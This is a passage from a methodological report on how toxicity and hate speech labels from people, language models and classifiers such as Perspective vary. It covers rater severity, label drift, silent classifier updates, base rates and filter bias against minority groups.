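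High agreement can also hide a faulty response scale. On a working scale, "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree" does. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the models' ratings with all the original answer options, the thresholds between answers were out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. If two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed well on dehumanisation (0.72) and violence (0.76), but less on genocide (0.55). Models can agree closely even if they rarely choose one of the answers, as long as they all avoid it on the same comments.

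Human annotators' answers can also have this fault. The corpus's creators found disordered thresholds in people's answers about genocide and merged the five options into two. Merging options may also help with models, but the company has to check the thresholds to know whether it should.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 didn't report even a basic agreement statistic corrected for chance. He selected the papers to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field may differ.

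### The same ranking with different labels

Whether a rank correlation of 0.916 justifies replacing people with models depends on how the labels are used. Suppose the company has 1,000 comments and asks one yes/no question of difficulty 0. The human annotators have a severity of 0 and the model has a severity of −1.

| Hatefulness | Comments | Chance of a human "yes" | Chance of a model "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
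| −3 | 500 | 5% | 12% |
| −2 | 250 | 12% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 150 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 70 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 30 | 88% | 95% |

The comments are in the same order in both columns. If the company wants the 100 worst comments for moderators to review, the human annotators and the model will pick the same ones. But if it labels a comment hateful whenever "yes" is more likely than "no", the annotators label 100 comments hateful and the model labels 250. The estimated prevalence rises from 10% to 25%, and an automatic filter using the model's labels deletes 150 comments that the annotators would have kept.

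The company can correct a uniform shift like this one by having people and the model rate the same sample, estimating the difference in severity and raising the model's threshold. This requires a score for each comment, because the company could not tell from the model's yes/no labels alone which 100 of the 250 to keep.

A single correction for all comments fails when the model's error depends on which group a comment is about. Suppose the model overrates hatefulness by one point, but only in comments about Muslims. It then rates such a comment at 1.5 when its hatefulness is 0.5, and ranks it above a comment about another group with a hatefulness of 1. Raising the threshold for all comments would not correct the ranking.

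The overall correlation is also weak evidence of agreement on borderline comments. The corpus covers such a wide range that almost any annotator can rank its extremes correctly. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.916 across all comments would imply a correlation of only about 0.3 within the middle fifth of the human scale. A filter's threshold always falls within a similarly narrow band of similar comments, where the ranking is least reliable.

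Refusals can also distort estimates of prevalence. Kimi K2.5 did not rate 104 of the 5,990 comments. If models refuse the most hateful comments most often, leaving out the unrated comments makes hate speech look rarer than it is.

### Tests for replacing human annotators

Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three human annotators and roughly 50 to 100 texts. The researcher sets aside one annotator and compares both that person's answers and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

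Because a model is cheaper than a human annotator, Calderon and colleagues let it do slightly worse and still count as beating the annotator. They allow a margin of 0.1 against crowdworkers and 0.2 against experts. Suppose a crowdworker matches the other annotators at least as well as the model does on 80% of comments, and the model matches them at least as well as the crowdworker does on 75%. With the 0.1 margin, the model's rate has to be significantly above 70%. A rate of 75% would meet that requirement with 1,000 comments, but not with 100.

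Among GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models of that generation, at least one passed on nine of ten datasets under some form of prompting. Results varied even within a task. For example, models rating images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

Passing the test is evidence that the model reproduces the annotators' collective answer about as well as an individual annotator does. Using the test means assuming that this answer is the right target. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. In the earlier example of a pool with 20 members of the targeted group and 80 outsiders, such a model would answer "not hateful", although most of the targeted group disagreed. Calderon and colleagues suggest modifying the test when minority opinions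 matter.

The test also requires the same annotators to label many of the same texts, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, human agreement on a three-level hate speech rating was 0.53, so disagreement was 0.47 and could rise by about 0.05.

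None of the models passed on that corpus. Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest a reason. A model that flags comments more readily than people do will lower agreement, even if it ranks the comments in the same order. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt, so passing on restaurant reviews is not a reason to trust a model on hate speech.

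Omar and colleagues checked their test on a set of images with known correct labels. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Hate speech has no such known labels, and they acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. Because the margin grows with human disagreement, even random answers can pass when people hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

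A model can pass against the whole pool of annotators without representing each group in it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators together. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model succeeded, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. This stricter test needs at least three labels per text from every group, which few safety datasets have.

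### Comments with more than one reasonable answer

Both replacement tests treat each human label as the annotator's full judgment. But an annotator forced to answer yes or no may find both answers reasonable and pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such forced choices affect the validation of models.

Suppose 30 of 100 annotators label a comment toxic and 70 label it not toxic. If all 70 firmly reject the toxic label, only 30% of annotators find it reasonable. But if 30 of the 70 would have accepted either label, 60% find it reasonable. A company that removes comments when at least half of annotators find the toxic label reasonable should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, so the company could not distinguish them by collecting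 more labels of the same kind.

Validation can go wrong when more than one label is reasonable and people and models choose between them differently. If people tend to label unclear cases "not toxic" and a model tends to label them "toxic", the model may look inaccurate even though it would rate the same answers as reasonable as people would. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary agreement with the majority label was an unreliable way to choose between models in such cases.

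They judged each model by its intended use instead. For filtering, they measured how often its decisions to keep or remove a text matched people's. For estimating prevalence, they compared the share of texts the model labelled toxic with the share people labelled toxic. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it wrongly flags 50 comments and misses 50 others, its prevalence estimate is exactly right, but it has made 100 wrong decisions.

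Guerdan and colleagues also compared five models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels. The dataset does not show how many of the annotators who didn't label a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as a label. They tried several assumptions about this number, and which model was best for filtering depended on the assumption.

They recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per text with this option was as useful for choosing a model as three yes/no ratings. This approach does not require a single correct label, but it still depends on who the annotators are. It also relies on the assumption that all annotators resolve an ambiguous text in the same way, which may not hold if some groups lean towards "toxic" when unsure and others lean away. The company could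 check this by asking a sample from each group which answers they would accept.

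## Labels whose meaning changes over time

Suppose the newspaper's annotators labelled 30% of forum comments toxic in 2020 and 20% in 2026. People often call such a change label drift, a term that covers three different things. The share of toxic comments, P(Y), may have fallen because the forum has become friendlier. People may have come to judge the same comment differently, which changes P(Y | X), the probability of a toxic label Y given the text X. Or the newspaper may have changed the instrument, for example by rewording the instructions or raising the threshold. This also changes P(Y | X), even though nobody's opinion of the text has changed.

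The toxicity rate is the average chance that a comment gets the label. It falls if people post milder comments or if the same comments become less likely to get the label. The rate alone cannot show which happened.

### Relabelling old comments

The newspaper can find out by having today's annotators relabel the 2020 comments twice, once with the current instructions and once with the 2020 instructions. The table shows the toxicity rates to expect if a single change caused the whole fall.

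| What changed | 2020 comments, current instructions | 2020 comments, 2020 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The forum has fewer toxic comments | 30% | 30% |
| People judge the same comments differently | 20% | 20% |
| The newspaper changed the instructions | 20% | 30% |

Several changes may happen at once. If the rate for the 2020 comments is now 25% with either set of instructions, changed judgements explain about half of the fall. Changes can also cancel out. The rate might stay at 30% because comments have become nastier while annotators have become more tolerant.

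The newspaper has to recruit the new annotators in the same way as the old ones, or it may mistake a change of annotators for a change in norms. It also needs to measure how much labels vary over short periods, by having some annotators label the same comments twice within a few weeks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites evidence that judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions.

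A language model could relabel the old comments more cheaply, but it may apply today's meanings to them. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, warn that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they always had been. They were compiling a list of 19 words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping a harmless one. To reduce the bias, they showed the model only the dictionary definitions of each word, without the word itself. This method would not work for whole comments.

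A real fall in toxicity may also change how annotators judge comments. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people started calling some purple dots blue. As a forum becomes friendlier, annotators might similarly start marking milder comments as toxic, which would hide part of the improvement.

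But the effect depends on the conditions. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, and feedback on their accuracy can determine which way they shift. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, found this reluctance when people got feedback. Without feedback, it found only a weak, statistically uncertain shift in the other direction. None of these experiments used toxic comments. The newspaper could guard against both effects by mixing in old comments, so that annotators always see a similar share of toxic ones.

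### Hate speech classifiers tested on different years

Slurs and coded insults change quickly. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a British political insult. Researchers have therefore tested whether classifiers perform worse on posts from other years, but their results often don't separate changes in language from changes in how common hate speech is.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 scores for hateful posts fell over the period, while their F1 scores for non-hateful posts rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word meanings and miss newer ones.

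A change in P(Y) explains much of this pattern. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post non-hateful. If so, its F1 for non-hateful posts depends only on *q*, the non-hateful share of posts, and equals 2*q* / (1 + *q*). It rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%. With these shares, one can calculate the other models' error rates from their published F1 values, assuming that they answered nearly every post.

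| Model | F1 for hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Hateful posts caught | Non-hateful posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50 and 0.38 | 49% and 49% | 44% and 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49 and 0.44 | 35% and 34% | 8% and 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 and 0.60 | 81% and 81% | 31% and 36% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72 and 0.50 | 79% and 70% | 41% and 45% |

mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline, was no worse at recognising hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017. Its F1 fell because hateful posts were rarer in 2022, so the same rate of false alarms produced more false alarms for each hateful post it caught. FLAN-T5-large did get worse, so changing language may have affected some models.

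Their second experiment avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one sentence replaced a word or phrase with a recently coined term of the same meaning. A model should give both sentences the same label, but 6 of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective in 3%.

They also checked whether models that do well on ordinary hate speech benchmarks do well on these two tests. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and every 90% confidence interval included zero. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but a good score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a model will perform well as language changes.

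For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets for hate speech, 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. A classifier trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 58% on tweets from 2013 and 88% on those from 2022. Hateful tweets were more common in later years, which tends to raise F1. But the classifier's recall, which does not depend directly on how common they are, also rose, from 52% to 86%.

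The first classifier's F1 was 30 points lower for 2013 than for 2022, but its use of labels from the 2020s may account for only about 4 of those points. A model trained on tweets from all ten years still had a gap of 26 points, with an F1 of 64% for 2013 and 90% for 2022. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, which may explain some of the rest.

The same three people labelled the tweets from every year, so the study holds the annotators' norms roughly constant and tests changes in the language. It cannot show whether Persian speakers in 2013 would have called the same tweets hateful. To measure a change in norms, researchers would need to compare labels made at the time with new labels for the same tweets.

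### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Even if language and norms stay the same, the labels a company gets from an outside classifier can change. The best-known case involves RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Developers have a language model complete the prompts, then score its completions with Perspective.

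In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the dataset in February 2023. The published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%.) The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from about 25,000 to 5,228, while the number in the lowest quarter rose from about 25,000 to 48,600.

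The texts were identical, so a change in P(Y) cannot explain the difference. A change in norms is also unlikely to explain the largest shifts. The toxicity score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Both sentences are innocuous, so Jigsaw had presumably corrected errors in the classifier. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and many of the largest increases were for unusual compound swear words that the old version had missed.

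The design of RealToxicityPrompts probably exaggerated the overall fall in toxicity scores. Few sentences on ordinary web pages score very high, but RealToxicityPrompts took a quarter of its sample from the top of the scale, so the sample will include many sentences that the old version overrated. A later version that makes different mistakes will give those sentences lower scores on average, even if it is no more accurate.

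This cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also fell for text that nobody had selected for high toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of a model that used UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. For each prompt, they took the highest score among 25 completions. The average of these highest scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the UDDIA results were only a few months old.

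Jigsaw announced some changes to Perspective in an online group but said it could not announce all of them. Hartmann and colleagues consider updates justified because slurs and coded language evolve. They object to Jigsaw retraining the model silently, without a changelog or a way for researchers to keep using an old version.

### Mixing old and new scores

Silent updates to Perspective affected comparisons between models on HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. The toxic fraction, meaning the share of output that Perspective classified as toxic, changed for 13 of them, which produced 24 changes of rank.

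In HELM's ranking of models from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. Its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but that was enough to move it 12 places because many models had similar scores. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B dropped two places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.096. The least toxic models kept roughly the same ranks. HELM's users could still rely on large differences between models, but not on the exact order of models with similar scores.

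Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare a new method with published results. Suppose an old method's published toxicity is 30%, and a new method scores 22% today. The new method looks better, but it is worse if the old method's output would score 20% today.

Another problem arises because researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many score a model's output with the current version of Perspective but sort the prompts by their published scores. Suppose the old version classified 100 prompts as toxic and 350 as non-toxic, and the new version classifies only 50 of the 100 as toxic. Suppose also that a model gives toxic completions to 60% of those 50 prompts, 20% of the 50 reclassified prompts and 10% of the other 350.

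| Prompt scores used | Toxic completions after toxic prompts | Toxic completions after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 of 100 (40%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| New | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 400 (11%) |

The model gives 75 toxic completions in both cases. With the old prompt scores, sentences about football clubs and arthropods count as toxic prompts. They seldom lead to toxic completions, so they make the model look better at handling toxic prompts than it is. The new scores move them to the non-toxic group, and the results for both groups get worse, because these prompts lead to fewer toxic completions than the remaining toxic prompts but more than the other non-toxic ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts, when they rescored the prompts as well as the output.

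### Perspective's closure and the archive of its scores

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that date, researchers will be unable to rescore anything with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 to preserve some of its scores. They released scores for about 5.9 million texts, including texts from RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments. Each record has scores for all six attributes and the time of the query. The archive does not include the texts, so each record also has an identifier for finding the text in the original dataset.

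Developers of a successor to Perspective can score the texts in the archive with their own tool and see where it disagrees with Perspective. Researchers can also compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 and 2023. Two German datasets appear twice in the archive because each has two public releases, which Hartmann and colleagues scored independently. If they scored the releases on different dates, comparing the two sets of scores might show whether Jigsaw changed the model in between.

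The archive cannot provide scores for texts outside it, such as the output of a model released in 2027. It also cannot recover the versions of Perspective that earlier researchers used, so researchers still cannot check a study's 2021 scores against the original instrument. The version that produced the archived scores is also unknown, because Perspective does not report one. Some texts may disappear too, since a few datasets contain only links to social media posts that users can delete.

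### Control sets

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores change, the maintainers should rescore all earlier models, and mark or remove any that they cannot rescore. Outsiders can monitor a provider in the same way. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly ran 3,121 texts through OpenAI's moderation service and several language models in the summer of 2025, and found changes that the providers had not announced. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that without such checks, an auditor cannot tell when old results no longer hold, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it.

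*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a control set to find out why the scores of a chatbot or similar product are falling. People label the control texts once, and the language model that judges the product rescores them at regular intervals. The texts and the human labels stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 test runs and never attributed it to the product.

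How often the company tests for a change also matters. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds its own small chance of a false alarm. Li's method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

The company should compare scores text by text, since increases and decreases can cancel out in the average. It also needs enough texts of each kind. If an update changes 2% of all labels at random, a control set of 200 texts has a 98% chance of including at least one changed label. But if the update changes 10% of labels in a single dialect, and only ten of the control texts are in that dialect, the chance is 65%.

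A control set can also link two versions of a scale. If both versions have scored the control texts, the company can estimate

new score = *A* × old score + *B*

where *A* is the standard deviation of the new scores divided by that of the old ones, and *B* is the new mean minus *A* times the old mean. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the new ones have 0.28 and 0.16. Then *A* is 0.8 and *B* is −0.04, so the old threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 0.36 on the new scale. If the company kept the threshold at 0.5, it would flag only comments that the old version would have scored at about 0.68 or higher.

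Such a formula, like a single correction for a model annotator's severity, fails if the ranking of the texts by score changes. The old version of Perspective may have given a real insult the same 0.87 as the sentence about the football club. A formula that uses only the old score can't separate the two, so the company would have to rescore the texts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines how updates to language models change the scores they give research proposals. The paper recommends adjusting the scores with a formula if an update only raises or lowers them, and rescoring if it changes the order of the proposals. It advises against using a new version that no longer separates good proposals from bad ones. An update to Mistral-Small had this fault and gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Zhang and Yang found that scoring control texts about 200 times was enough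 to distinguish these three cases.

Each model update needs testing because its effect is hard to predict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five updates changed how severely the models scored essays, but not in a consistent direction. One update to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet brought its scores closer to human raters' scores, and the next moved them further away.

The choice of control texts affects how large the change appears. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their control set, which included proposals chosen as clearly good or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. The company should therefore draw most of its control texts from the material it labels and add extra texts near the threshold.

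Control texts also become outdated. A set from 2020 contains no slurs coined in 2026, so a classifier could score every text in it correctly and still miss those slurs. The company can add new texts every year and keep most of the old ones. People also need to relabel a sample of the old texts periodically, because rescoring them with a classifier shows changes in the classifier but not in what readers find toxic. If readers' judgements have changed, the company has to decide whether to measure toxicity by the norms of 2020 or by current ones. A study of long-term trends needs one standard for all years, while a moderation filter should usually follow the norms of its current readers.

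## Moving a label into a new deployment setting

The company in the forum example used a classifier built on forum comments to label web pages, and then its own model's answers. The labels may mean something different in these new settings, even if the definition, annotators and classifier version stay the same. Toxic text may be much rarer than on the forum, and readers may meet the same words in different circumstances.

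### Scoring a model's output with a forum label

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of this move. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways of making it less toxic. They removed pages with high Perspective scores from the training data, used a second classifier to choose the least toxic of up to four candidate outputs, and steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text.

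They then had the models complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each. The original model produced at least one completion with a Perspective score above 0.5 for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of non-toxic ones. With both the strictest training filter and the second classifier, these figures fell to 8% and 1%.

Human ratings partly confirmed the improvement. At least three annotators rated each of 300 completions per model, and models with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings too. But the two measures diverged for completions with Perspective scores above 0.75. Welbl and colleagues report that the average Perspective score of these completions stayed at about 0.85 as detoxification got stronger, while human toxicity ratings fell to nearly zero, which means most of these completions were now harmless.

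The annotators' task differed slightly from Perspective's, because they judged whether a completion added to the toxicity of its prompt. This difference cannot explain why the gap widened, since they judged the original model's completions the same way, and Perspective's scores for those completions matched their ratings much better. A more likely cause is how Perspective scores text containing certain words. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the completions that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

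### How rare harm changes the meaning of a flag

Most of a classifier's flags can become wrong even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose the company's classifier flags 90% of harmful texts (a sensitivity of 0.90) and leaves 95% of harmless texts unflagged (a specificity of 0.95). The table shows what happens when it checks 10,000 texts.

| Share of texts that are harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
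|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

When harm is rare, even a low error rate on harmless texts produces more false flags than correct ones. Detoxifying a model moves it down this table, to lower rates of harm, which probably explains some of the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found. When the true rate is 1%, the classifier flags 5.9% of texts, so the company would overstate its model's toxicity almost sixfold if it reported that share without correcting for the classifier's errors.

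Test datasets often contain a much higher share of harmful content than ordinary traffic does. Yue and Vance (2026) compared several labelled datasets in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. Annotators had labelled 7.6% of news comments as toxic and 43.3% of posts in a set of Gab conversations as hate speech. The Gab rate was higher because the dataset's creators had searched for hateful keywords. The classifier in the table would be right in 93% of its flags at the Gab rate and 60% at the news rate. A developer who measured its precision on the Gab set would therefore overestimate its precision on a news site.

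The same arithmetic applies to Perspective's scores, which are calibrated on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic. If a score of 0.9 is accurate under that assumption, the odds that the comment is toxic are 9 to 1. Where only 1% of comments are toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this comment fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This conversion is correct only if toxic comments have the same distribution of scores in both settings, and harmless comments do too. Adjusting for rarity doesn't correct any additional errors the classifier makes on the new kind of text.

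Refusal rates need a similar adjustment. Yu and colleagues used benchmark refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of the total, respectively. Multiplying each category's unrefused share by its frequency in WildChat gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hate or toxicity requests per 100,000. If the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's, exposure differs roughly sixfold between the two categories, even though their benchmark refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

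When developers filter training data, the share of false alarms depends on where they set the cut-off. Only 0.6% of C4 documents had a Perspective score of at least 0.5, so Perspective's specificity at that cut-off must have been far above 95%. But if only 0.2% of the documents were actually toxic, at least two thirds of the flags were wrong. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual language model, removed a fixed share of documents instead. It trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, then deleted the 5% of web documents with the highest scores in each language. If 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four fifths of the deleted ones would be non-toxic, however well the classifier ranked them.

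A developer with billions of documents may not mind losing some harmless ones. The loss matters more if the deleted documents are disproportionately by or about particular groups.

### Whose language the filters remove

Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring each model's loss, which is high when the model predicts a text poorly. Their strictest filter left only 22% of the original training documents, and the resulting model predicted web text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The damage was uneven:

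- The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, its loss rose more for the women.
- Of the ethnic groups compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and suffered the largest increase.
- Loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although the original model already predicted the former worse.

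*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern using perplexity, a related measure of prediction error. Steering a model away from toxic wording raised its perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Automatic scores were misleading for the filtered models too. Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one completion that Perspective scored as toxic after tweets in African American English, compared with 14% after tweets in White-aligned English. Human annotators saw no such gap, giving average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

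These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, but developers still filter training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in those reports. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in recent open training datasets, though toxicity filters are only one possible cause.

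In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training filters and three guard models on sentences from web pages. They compared groups using only the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of those that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. One filter, a list of slurs, flagged the transgender mentions slightly less often than the cisgender ones. As with the dialect comparisons, higher rates alone do not prove bias.

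Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. These figures probably overstate the usual error rate, since Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Developers also built the guard models to check chatbot conversations, but the audit gave them isolated sentences from the web as if a user had typed them. The audit is strong evidence against using these models to filter web pages, but weaker evidence about their performance in a chatbot.

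### One classifier as filter, labeller and grader

A company is unlikely to notice such errors if it uses the same classifier at every stage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 web pages are toxic, ten with crude insults and ten with coded ones. The classifier flags the ten crude pages and 30 harmless pages about gay life, but misses the coded insults. The company deletes the 40 flagged pages and trains a model on the rest.

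The model will rarely produce crude insults, but it may have learned the coded ones, and it has seen less harmless writing about gay people. The company grades the model's output with the same classifier, which again misses the coded insults. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, but the model now writes less of it. The company therefore sees a toxicity score close to zero, even though its filter removed only half of the toxic pages and three quarters of what it deleted was harmless.

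Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in research that relied on Perspective. Researchers used its scores to filter training data and as labels to train other classifiers and systems for controlling a model's output. They then evaluated the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A system that copied Perspective's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on published uses of the tool and have not measured how much the loop inflated any particular result.

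An evaluation can still be circular when the filter and the test use different classifiers. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because it closely matched their automatic test. To filter the model's output, they used another classifier so that Perspective would not evaluate text it had selected. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, whose annotators chose from the same four toxicity labels as Perspective's, so the two classifiers could share errors that came from the labels.

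Human ratings provided a more independent check, and the ratings of high-scoring completions revealed the false alarms. Annotators also have to read low-scoring completions to find toxic text that the classifier missed. Neither sample shows what the model can no longer generate, so the company would also need to test the model on harmless text about the affected groups.

### Judging a comment with and without its conversation

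Perspective scores each text in isolation, and many annotators also see comments without the surrounding conversation. A comment such as "Keep the hell out" may look hostile on its own, even when it is a reply to someone trying to remember the title of a film.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowdworkers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine became toxic and four became non-toxic.

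The 5.2% change is large relative to the number of toxic comments. Annotators labelled 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, and nine of those 16 were not labelled toxic when shown alone. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may reflect differences between the two groups of annotators. Still, high overall agreement between the two sets of labels can hide disagreement about most of the toxic comments.

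A larger study found a change in the opposite direction. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news comments that annotators had already labelled without context and had five new annotators label each one with the previous comment shown. The share of annotators who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. For "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", it rose from 37% among annotators who saw the comment alone to 80% among those who also saw the comment it answered.

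Chance probably produced many of the smaller changes. If one person in ten would call a comment toxic, a panel of five will include no such person 59% of the time, so two panels will often give different scores. When Xenos and colleagues reduced the scores to a yes/no label, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

The earlier study found more toxicity with context and Xenos and colleagues found less, though they describe the results as consistent. The studies used different websites and annotators, and the later one compared new labels with older ones. Together they suggest that context matters for a minority of comments, but they don't give the company a general correction for labels made without context.

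The company also cannot assume that a language model will use the context as people do. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments and compared its labels with those of crowdworkers, who had seen each comment without its context. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words, such as "you", and 51% of those with at least four. Individual crowdworkers flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

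This error changed a finding about how conversations develop. The share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's, because people address each other more often deep in a thread. In a smaller sample, changing "you" to the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the previous comment increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

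Showing the previous comment also strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies in annotators' labels but weakened it in the language models' labels.

Yue and Vance found the same sensitivity to "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. A company that had checked Haiku only on chatbot conversations would have missed a serious error on its forum.

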